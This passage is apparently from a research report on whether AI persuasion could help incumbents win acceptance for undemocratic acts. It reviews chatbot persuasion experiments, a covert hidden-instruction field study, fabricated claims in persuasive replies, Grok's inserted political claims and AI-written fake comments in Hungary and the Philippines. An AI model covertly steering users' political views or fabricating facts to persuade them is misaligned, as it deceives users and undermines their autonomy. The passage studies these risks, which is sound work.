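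In the second, non-punishers gain from living alongside disruptors, and the two groups can squeeze defenders out together. Let *b* be the defenders' growth rate when they are rare among disruptors, *g* the disruptors' growth rate when they are rare among non-punishers, and *a* the rate at which defenders decline when they are rare among non-punishers. Defenders disappear if the non-punishers' own growth rate among disruptors is at least

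bg / (g + a)

Suppose *b* is 4 and *g* is 2. If *a* is 2, the threshold is 2. Non-punishers with a growth rate of 3 are above it, so defenders die out even though they do better against disruptors (4) than non-punishers do (3). Disruptors end up as 40 percent of the population. If the public resents defenders less and *a* falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 3.2 and defenders survive. If the model's two remaining rates were 1, defenders would make up only about 6 percent of the population, but that would be enough to lower the disruptors' share to 35 percent.

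The first pattern is less stable in small populations, where a strategy can die out. In simulations with 1,000 people and no way for a lost strategy to return, non-punishers disappeared first in 74 percent of runs, and defenders took over the whole population in 73 percent. When people sometimes switched strategy at random, disruptors kept coming back. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors held a majority 19 to 45 percent of the time.

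Existing research supports the model's two components separately. Graham and Svolik's experiment shows that many voters hardly punish rule-breaking, and other studies show that violent or extreme protest reduces support for a movement. Nobody has tested whether the voters who hardly punish rule-breaking are also the ones who withdraw support from protesters. The evidence on protest also concerns tactics such as violence, and Topaz notes that it doesn't show that peaceful protest, criticism or lawsuits reduce support. Both patterns also depend on the untested assumption that defenders lose support among non-punishers even when nobody is breaking the rules.

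In the May 2021 Salvadoran survey, 69.3 percent agreed with replacing the judges, and 60.5 percent agreed with Bukele publicly criticizing people who opposed his decisions. At least 29.8 percent must have agreed with both, and the share would be about 42 percent if the two opinions were unrelated. But 75.8 percent said that people in a democracy have a right to strike and protest, so many of the Salvadorans who approved of Bukele's criticism of his opponents also supported that right.

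If Topaz is right, an incumbent could gain as much by making protesters look dangerous as by defending the undemocratic act. That would matter most after an election is postponed or its result reversed, when resistance depends mainly on protest. Yoon had little basis for portraying South Korea's protesters as dangerous, because they stayed peaceful and his own decree had caused the disorder.

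## How far AI conversations change political attitudes

Fujimori, Bukele and Yoon spoke to the public through speeches, broadcasts and posts, which give everyone the same message. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can talk to each person separately and answer their objections. Researchers have tested how well these conversations change people's minds, but mostly about ordinary policies and candidates rather than undemocratic acts.

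*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted by text with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the same statements again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

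People may also change their answers because the first set of questions made them think. A control group therefore answered the questions without a persuasive conversation. Suppose people who discuss the retirement age of judges with a model move from an average of 40 to 52, while the control group moves from 40 to 43. The effect of the conversation is then 9 points. The actual average effect was 9.4 points, and it was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position.

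A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more. The advantage of conversation is disputed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one.

### Size, training and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. The table gives their results in points on the 100-point scale.

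| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than the later training that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Two equally large versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. That is slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

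The study's most successful persuasion training used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate previously successful conversations did not measurably increase persuasion.

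Anyone can download a small open model and remove its safeguards, so an incumbent may not need an AI company's cooperation to run a persuasive chatbot. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the second model, which picked the replies, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service.

Giving models information about participants made surprisingly little difference. Some models were given participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and others were also given their age, education and party, but no method added more than one point. This may be because people can already tell the model what matters to them during the conversation. If this result holds elsewhere, a government that knows a great deal about its citizens has less of an advantage than many people fear.

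### Facts and falsehoods

The researchers gave each model one of eight sets of instructions. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

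Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web access fact-check 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It judged 81 percent of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

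The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. A typical conversation with these combinations contained 22.5 factual claims, 30 percent of them (almost seven) inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, with 16 percent (roughly one) inaccurate.

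The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, a senior author on the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts fabricating. An incumbent with a real backlog of court cases might therefore be able to argue persuasively for adding judges while telling very few lies.

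### Candidates and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change people's choice of national leader, which most voters hold more firmly. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Before and after the conversation, they rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

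In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. It would still leave most Trump voters supporting him, since someone at 90 would move to about 86.

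Some people changed how they said they would vote. The share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with a chatbot supporting her than after one with a chatbot supporting Trump. The chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. An incumbent could use this effect to turn out loyal supporters without converting anyone.

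The effects were much larger in 2025, when Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their national elections. The chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between people who had talked to chatbots for opposing candidates fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki, Poland's right-wing candidate, moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

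In all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made less accurate claims. The gap was about 22 points on a 100-point accuracy scale in the United States and 5 to 6 points in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also found the American gap in the opening messages of 12 other models. They used an AI model to judge accuracy, but a group of Americans split about evenly between the parties generally agreed with its ratings.

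The largest shifts came in a separate experiment, with about 500 participants, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Even strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards a yes vote compared with a control group. The conversations also changed attitudes towards legalising drugs in general by about 9 points, but did not change attitudes towards cannabis, about which many people had probably already made up their minds.

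### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

These experiments used models available by spring 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven comparable or newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 Americans. Some participants discussed whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states offer their own residents. Others discussed raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

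Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who supported each position, so their effects are changes in that share rather than movements along a scale. In the first experiment, in August 2025, the chatbots increased support for the lower fees by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a real advocate's video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5. The chatbots also raised opposition to the minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a campaign advertisement. The 5.9 figure is less certain because the advertisement's video failed to play and the researchers adapted a result from an earlier study.

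The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. Some of the chatbots' advantage over video may come from the extra time and information rather than from anything special about AI. A campaign would still benefit if it could get people to talk for that long.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues gave 6,157 people a second test in which the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The order was the same on both issues, although the margins of error overlap. The models hardly ever refused the task, though in one conversation Claude declined to take a side and discussed both sides. The experiment does not show whether any of them would refuse to argue for cancelling an election.

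All four models moved people further towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. This difference may be due more to the participants than to the models, because only people who began on the Republican side heard the Democratic case, and only people who began on the Democratic side heard the Republican case.

Chen and colleagues also told half of the chatbots to use facts, an instruction that had worked very well for Hackenburg and colleagues. Overall, it didn't help. In the November experiment it reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and in August it had also reduced the effect of the older GPT-4.1. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but by at most about three points, which could easily be chance.

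When GPT-5 had no instructions about facts, it often urged people to do something specific, such as calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations that included such appeals, whereas citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with the amount of change. However, a chatbot may make these appeals only once the person has started to agree, so they could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

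The Canadian and Polish results still suggest that facts matter, because the chatbots were much less persuasive without them. Chen and colleagues reply that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. Both findings could also be right if a chatbot needs some facts to be convincing but gains little from doubling their number. Newer models may offer enough facts without being told to. Special instructions would then do little to help a campaign, because an ordinary commercial chatbot would already be close to its most persuasive.

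### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. At that rate, a 9-point effect would shrink to between 3 and 4 points. In the American megastudy, the treatments' effect on support for undemocratic practices had almost vanished after two weeks. The difference may be due to the topic as much as the method, but nobody has compared the two directly.

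Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the change in candidate preference lasted more than a month in the United States. They calculated this by comparing how far each person had moved straight after the conversation with how far she had moved by the follow-up. A simpler test compares everyone who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with everyone who talked to the pro-Trump one. At the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference between these groups was about a quarter of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in intention to vote for Harris persisted more, at 3.0 percentage points, but there was no gap in intention to vote for Trump.

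A month would cover the first weeks after a postponed election, when an incumbent most needs people to stay at home. However, most of the experiments measured opinions, not behaviour such as staying at home. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (April 2026) is an exception, and reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, including signing petitions. It also warns that a method which changes attitudes does not always change behaviour to the same extent. Signing a petition takes a few seconds, so the result is a poor guide to whether a chatbot could keep someone away from a protest.

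### Warning people about bias

People might resist a chatbot if they believed it favoured the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each discussed the belief with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the consensus among economists without deception.

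Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from material slanted against their party. The strongest version of this message added true details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning cut persuasion by 28 percent (uncertainty range 16 to 40 percent). Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34 percent abandoned it completely without the warning and 22 percent did with it. Warned participants stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

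The warning may have reduced the effect by somewhat more than 28 percent. DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people who agreed with a mistaken statement, and some of them would probably have agreed less when asked again, even without a conversation. If this explains 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the conversation lowered agreement by 1.0 point without the warning and 0.66 with it. The warning would then have reduced the effect by 34 percent, which still leaves most of it in place.

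A warning like this would protect an incumbent's opponents more than its supporters. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the AI was biased against their own party, and an incumbent's supporters would have no reason to think that about a chatbot their party ran. The experiment didn't test whether they would be suspicious of a chatbot biased in their favor.

### Familiar leaders and unfamiliar policies

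Chatbots moved opinions on psychedelic drugs much further than opinions on Harris and Trump. Converting the results into standard deviations (SDs) helps show whether this is just a difference between scales. Lin and colleagues' regression tables imply an SD of about 43 points for candidate preference in the United States and about 38 in Canada and Poland. For Hackenburg and colleagues, the table uses an assumed SD of 25 to 30 points. Chen and colleagues' results give only minimum effect sizes, because the SD of a yes-or-no answer can't exceed 50 percentage points.

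In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, but covert persuasion over a longer period moved them far less.

| Topic | What the figure compares | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris or Trump | Two opposing chatbots | 0.07 SD | Lin and colleagues |
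| Canadian party leaders | Two opposing chatbots | 0.27 SD | Lin and colleagues |
| Polish presidential candidates | Two opposing chatbots | 0.26 SD | Lin and colleagues |
| Psychedelic drugs, people without extreme views | Two opposing chatbots | About 0.8 SD | Lin and colleagues |
| Minimum wage | Chatbot and no persuasion | At least 0.27 SD | Chen and colleagues |
| College fees for immigrants | Chatbot and no persuasion | At least 0.41 SD | Chen and colleagues |
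| Universal basic income | Chatbot and unrelated conversation | 0.36 SD | *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* |
| British political issues | Chatbot and no persuasion | About 0.3 to 0.4 SD | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Mistaken economic beliefs | Before and after | 0.84 SD | DiGiuseppe and Robison |

When two chatbots argue opposite sides, both widen the gap between the groups they talk to, so each accounts for only about half of it. On that basis, a single chatbot moved opinion on psychedelic drugs by about 0.4 SD, similar to the other policy results, and opinion on Harris and Trump by only 0.03 to 0.04 SD. The figure for economic beliefs is probably too high, because it includes any change that would have happened without the conversation.

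Party loyalty seems to protect people's choice of leader much better than their opinions on policy. Chatbots changed many minds about immigration and the minimum wage, even though both issues divide Democrats from Republicans. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, likewise found that AI-written messages changed attitudes towards an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. These results don't fit very well with the explanation that people resist persuasion when their party is at stake.

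Familiarity with the candidates probably matters as well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. By the autumn of 2024, most Americans already knew a lot about Trump. Mark Carney in Canada and Nawrocki in Poland were newcomers to electoral politics, which may help explain why chatbots had several times more effect on voters there than in the United States. But the countries differ in too many other ways for three elections to show whether familiarity was the cause.

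Feelings about the parties followed the same pattern. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader felt 3.9 points warmer towards his party, on a 100-point scale, than people who talked to one supporting his rival. In the United States, which candidate the chatbot supported changed feelings towards the Democrats and the Republicans by no more than 0.3 points.

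## Whether AI persuasion reaches people outside experiments

In nearly all the experiments on AI conversations, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic. A campaign can't count on people wanting to have these discussions. In late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 6 percent touched on politics or social issues of any kind.

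Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla cite these figures in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their field experiment tested the effect of covertly adding political arguments to ordinary chatbot conversations.

### A chatbot with hidden instructions

The three researchers built their own assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, as commercial chatbots have. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants used the assistant for four weeks, which gave them time to get used to it and trust it.

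The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without those instructions. The other 632 used the ordinary assistant too, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

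The assistant had hidden instructions to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on topics like jobs, taxes or poverty. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into many everyday conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
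| Change in views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| In an imagined vote on $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and the one-point change in the hypothetical vote was not significant. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

The assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had come across the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic questions on the home page. That raised the share, but only to 60 percent by the end.

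### The effect on the people it reached

The 0.034 SD effect is an intent-to-treat estimate, so it includes the 40 percent of people whom the argument never reached. Dividing it by 0.6 gives an effect of roughly 0.057 SD among the people it did reach. This assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never encountered the topic, and that nobody in the other groups heard the same arguments from the ordinary assistant.

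The second assumption isn't quite right, because users sometimes bring up basic income themselves. The assistant also hedged some of its remarks, especially those against basic income. Velez and colleagues therefore compared the share of each group that had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued the intended side. The hidden instructions raised that share by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 SD per person reached, with an uncertainty range from zero to 0.136 SD. This calculation requires assuming that the instructions didn't make anyone less likely to hear the argument.

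On either estimate, someone who read the covert argument changed their view less than a fifth as much as someone who had the open conversation. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the weak result. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also read them while trying to do something else.

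Hearing more covert arguments didn't seem to change people's views more. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such arguments heard 1.9 on average, and those with the fewest openings heard 0.8, but the first group's views moved no further than the second's. Both averages are small, so the comparison doesn't show what dozens of arguments would do.

The effect of the remarks may also have faded quickly. The covert instructions moved views by 0.099 SD among people whose conversations offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and by 0.059 SD when the researchers included openings from the whole week before it. This is only weak evidence of fading, because people who happened to discuss money just before a survey may differ from others.

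Hidden instructions worked better when people were already discussing the topic. In an earlier test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, and secretly told it to present social media favourably to some of them. This shifted views by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later.

Users partly noticed the covert persuasion. The covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them (by 0.12 to 0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it (by 0.11 SD), so a company that tried covert persuasion could lose customers.

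### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work even less well on a divisive issue or in a major election. Chatbots would also have fewer chances to attempt it, because people discuss divisive issues with them less often. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform, while immigration made up 0.3 percent and abortion 0.04 percent.

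A postponed election might be different, though nobody has tested this. If a government called off a vote, many people who never discuss politics with a chatbot might ask one whether the decision was legal and why it was necessary. The chatbot would then be replying to people who wanted an answer, which is closer to the social media test than to a stray remark about basic income.

An incumbent could also run a campaign for longer than eight weeks. Velez and colleagues cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks after the experiment because the effect was so small, so it is unknown how long the covert effect lasts. They changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the model to be more persuasive. Such training increased the effect of open conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

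A state-run service would remove one of the obstacles, because people who need it to renew a permit or claim a benefit can't abandon it as easily as a commercial chatbot that annoys them. It could also raise a topic with every user. If it made the same kind of brief remarks and all its users responded like those reached in the experiment, the average effect would double to about 0.07 SD. That is still small, and users might be more suspicious of a government's chatbot than of an unfamiliar one run by a university. To have a much larger effect, the service would have to draw people into open political conversations.

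### What a conversation costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a campaign would pay for such conversations. In its experiments, which used older models than the frontier models compared in the previous section, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, the chatbots and the videos each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later.

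The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot. If each conversation raises lasting support by 5 percentage points, a campaign needs 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter, so each supporter costs 20 times as much as a conversation.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Social media advertisements | $3.68 | $74 |
| Social media advertisements offering $1 to talk | $2.64 | $53 |
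| A website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version gives a range of $48 to $75. The figure for standard campaign methods is about $100 in both versions, which makes chatbots look cheaper.

That comparison depends heavily on how much of the survey effect the researchers assumed would survive in real life. People pay more attention to a video in a survey than to an advertisement before a YouTube clip, so the researchers asked 12 experts to estimate how much would remain. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent. They therefore assumed that an advertisement costing $50 per 1,000 views would persuade only 5 in every 10,000 viewers. With the median answer, it would persuade 70 in every 10,000, at about $7 per voter persuaded.

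They made no such reduction for chatbots, although people recruited through social media engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. Advertising could therefore easily be cheaper. But newer chatbots are more persuasive, and if the lasting effect were one and a half times as large, the cost of using them would fall to between $32 and $50 per voter.

Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 5 percent of those 73 changed their minds for good, that would be about 4 of every 10,000 people who saw the advertisement. A video advertisement matches that rate even on the most pessimistic expert's estimate, because people don't have to do anything once it starts. The survey website has only about 110,000 active American users, so talking to all of them would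 produce about 5,500 votes.

These costs are for changing opinions on ordinary policies. Persuading somebody to accept a cancelled election could cost far more, or it could cost less if the campaign only needed to keep its own supporters calm.

### How people judge AI outreach

AI outreach may also damage a campaign's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a person or a chatbot, and whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade.

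Using a chatbot lowered the acceptability of the outreach by almost 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in both countries, or about 0.4 SD. People also rated the organisation behind the outreach about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Declaring an aim to persuade had similar negative effects, and it increased people's sense that their freedom was under threat much more than using AI did.

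But the chatbot did not measurably change people's willingness to take part. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to a chatbot than to a human campaigner, so a chatbot might reach some people who would not open the door to a canvasser.

Survey answers are a weak guide to whether people would take part, given how few responded to the social media advertisements. The imagined campaign also always opposed the participant's view, and an incumbent's own supporters might mind a chatbot less if it came from their side. People also can't object to AI they don't notice. European Union law requires campaigns to label AI-generated political advertisements, but it was not due to apply fully until August 2026, four months after Hungary's election, according to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026).

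### What an incumbent can add

An ordinary campaign has to buy people's attention, but an incumbent may already have it through government announcements and friendly broadcasters. Some governments also control the networks that carry everyone else's messages. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that Russia drew up a list of services that should keep working during internet shutdowns, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, Max. In 2025 Kyrgyzstan's president gave a state company a temporary monopoly on international internet traffic.

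Governments can also put pressure on technology companies. Since February 2026, India has required social media platforms to remove content within three hours of the authorities flagging it, down from 36 hours. Rules like this help an incumbent silence critics, and politicians' justifications seem to work best when nobody disputes them. But such rules don't make a chatbot argue the government's case.

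A company can make its chatbot insert political claims into conversations by changing its instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. Users noticed quickly because the remarks were out of place. A government that forced a company to make subtler changes would be harder to catch, although Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect such changes by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

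An incumbent can avoid the companies by running an open model, such as DeepSeek V3.2, the default model in the field experiment. In a separate test with paid participants, a single open conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved views on basic income by 0.56 SD. It is harder to find people who will talk to such a model for several minutes than to obtain the model.

Governments may be able to persuade people without chatbot conversations if people watch their videos. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026), a study that didn't involve AI, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos supporting the law reduced the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from about 11 percent to about 7. Critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. As in the chatbot experiments, the researchers made sure that participants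 saw the material, so the study doesn't show whether people would watch it on their own. But it measured willingness to object to a government, which is closer to tolerance of undemocratic acts than an opinion about the minimum wage is.

### The AI campaign that failed in Hungary

Hungary's 2026 election is the best-documented case of a governing party using AI on a large scale. In January, the Budapest branch of Fidesz posted an AI-generated video in which a Hungarian soldier is executed while his daughter waits at home. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) reports that other AI videos from a group close to the party got millions of views. One showed the European Commission president phoning the opposition leader, Péter Magyar. Similar war videos on obscure Facebook pages targeted voters in the justice minister's constituency.

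The videos were part of a much larger operation. Fidesz and its allies controlled about 80 percent of the country's media by some estimates, according to CHESNO's *Peace, Zelensky, Druzhba*. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, found that AI-generated political images played a dominant role on the Facebook pages of government-controlled media. Pro-government outlets circulated an AI-written version of the opposition's manifesto that included a tax on pets. A court ruled that claims that the opposition planned austerity were false, but a tabloid repeating such claims still went to every household.

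*Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, describes a telephone survey of 1,000 adults about two weeks before the vote. Seventy-three percent said they had come across AI-generated content on social media, and 37 percent said that manipulated content had fooled them at some point. Ninety percent called its use in politics entirely unacceptable.

Few people outside the party's base seem to have accepted the campaign's main message, that an opposition victory would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail* cites polls in which the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. In another survey, 62 percent of the public rejected the claim that Ukraine and Western actors wanted to draw Hungary into the war, although 78 percent of government supporters accepted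 it.

These polls don't measure the effect of the AI videos. Fear of war might have fallen further without them, and government supporters may have believed the claim before seeing any. Magyar had also warned voters about smears in advance. Bad execution may also have weakened the campaign. One expert interviewed in Global Voices' *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (2026) thought Fidesz had used AI too early and too crudely, with images such as a German politician leading Magyar on a leash.

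Fidesz also lost its advantage in paid advertising when Meta and Google suspended political ads. Before that, the party and its allies had spent €9.2 million on the two companies' platforms, 87 percent of all political ad spending there. Some pro-government pages got around the ban, but their ads didn't make up for the loss. So even an incumbent that dominates the national media can depend on foreign companies to reach voters online.

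Elsewhere, there is plenty of evidence that people use AI in elections but little evidence of its effects. *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* (Kennedy, 2026) describes AI-generated posts by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before the country's 2026 election, including one that showed him laughing uncontrollably beside Donald Trump. A quarter of Israelis said in a survey that they were considering or intending to use chatbots to decide how to vote. In the United States, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported more than 200 AI-made commercials and noted that their effect was still unknown. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites an estimate that campaigns spent nearly $80 million on broadcasting AI advertisements in the 2026 cycle. That total isn't limited to incumbents, and an advertisement made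 with AI may be no more persuasive than an ordinary one.

### AI accounts that fake public agreement

An incumbent could also use AI to run fake accounts that convince people who object to an undemocratic act that few others object. This could undermine the coordination that Weingast and Fearon describe.

Suppose a news report about a postponed election attracts 100 comments, 70 of them against the postponement. If an operator then adds 200 AI-written comments in favour, the share opposed falls from 70 percent to 23 percent. A reader who was thinking of protesting may still object just as strongly, but she now has reason to think that most people don't.

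Before AI, governments and their allies paid people to pose as ordinary users online. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) tracks 21 aspects of internet freedom, of which manipulation of online information has worsened the most consistently over 15 years. AI makes such posts cheaper and more varied. Dozens of accounts posting the same sentence are easy to spot, but a model can reword it in hundreds of ways. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, describes this use of AI to make coordinated messages look like separate, authentic voices. It also found that social context still limits what content catches on.

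In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts connected to a marketing company in the Philippines that had used ChatGPT to write comments, most of them praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticising his vice-president, Sara Duterte. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) says the company analysed posts about political events, chose themes for the replies and generated comments in bulk, each up to ten words long. Dozens of accounts posted them under the operation's own TikTok videos and under major news outlets' reports on Facebook. OpenAI doesn't say who paid for this pro-government campaign, so the government may not have been behind it.

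The operation posted thousands of comments. Of those OpenAI found, most had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more. The operation failed by the usual standards, but likes are a poor measure of whether comments create a false impression of public opinion. Someone who reads 30 comments praising the president under a news report may conclude that he is popular without responding to any of them. OpenAI couldn't see how many people read the comments or what they inferred about other Filipinos' views.

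A network linked to Russia used a similar method. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes batches of short AI-written comments that appeared on X and Telegram, in some cases from accounts with no visible connection to the network. The report doesn't measure whether the comments changed what readers thought others believed.

In Hungary, Fidesz tried to create an impression of enthusiasm with real supporters. It organised Facebook groups to tell them which posts to like, share and comment on, but the posts got little engagement, according to Euronews (2026). Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts attracted 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's.

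Political Capital argues that Fidesz benefited for years because many dissatisfied Hungarians saw another Orbán victory as inevitable, which made opposition seem pointless. That changed after Magyar's new party won 30 percent of the vote in the 2024 European elections. By June 2025, 42 percent of people expected the opposition to win the next national election, while 38 percent expected Fidesz to win. Fake comments can't easily hide an election result or a large crowd, so they are probably most useful when people have little other evidence of what their neighbours think, such as in the first hours after a surprise announcement.

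Faking agreement can also mislead the incumbent. Political Capital concludes that Fidesz's leaders came to believe their own claims that victory was certain, partly because they kept getting reassuring results from government-aligned polls. An incumbent who similarly overestimates public support for an undemocratic act may go ahead with it and face a backlash he didn't expect.

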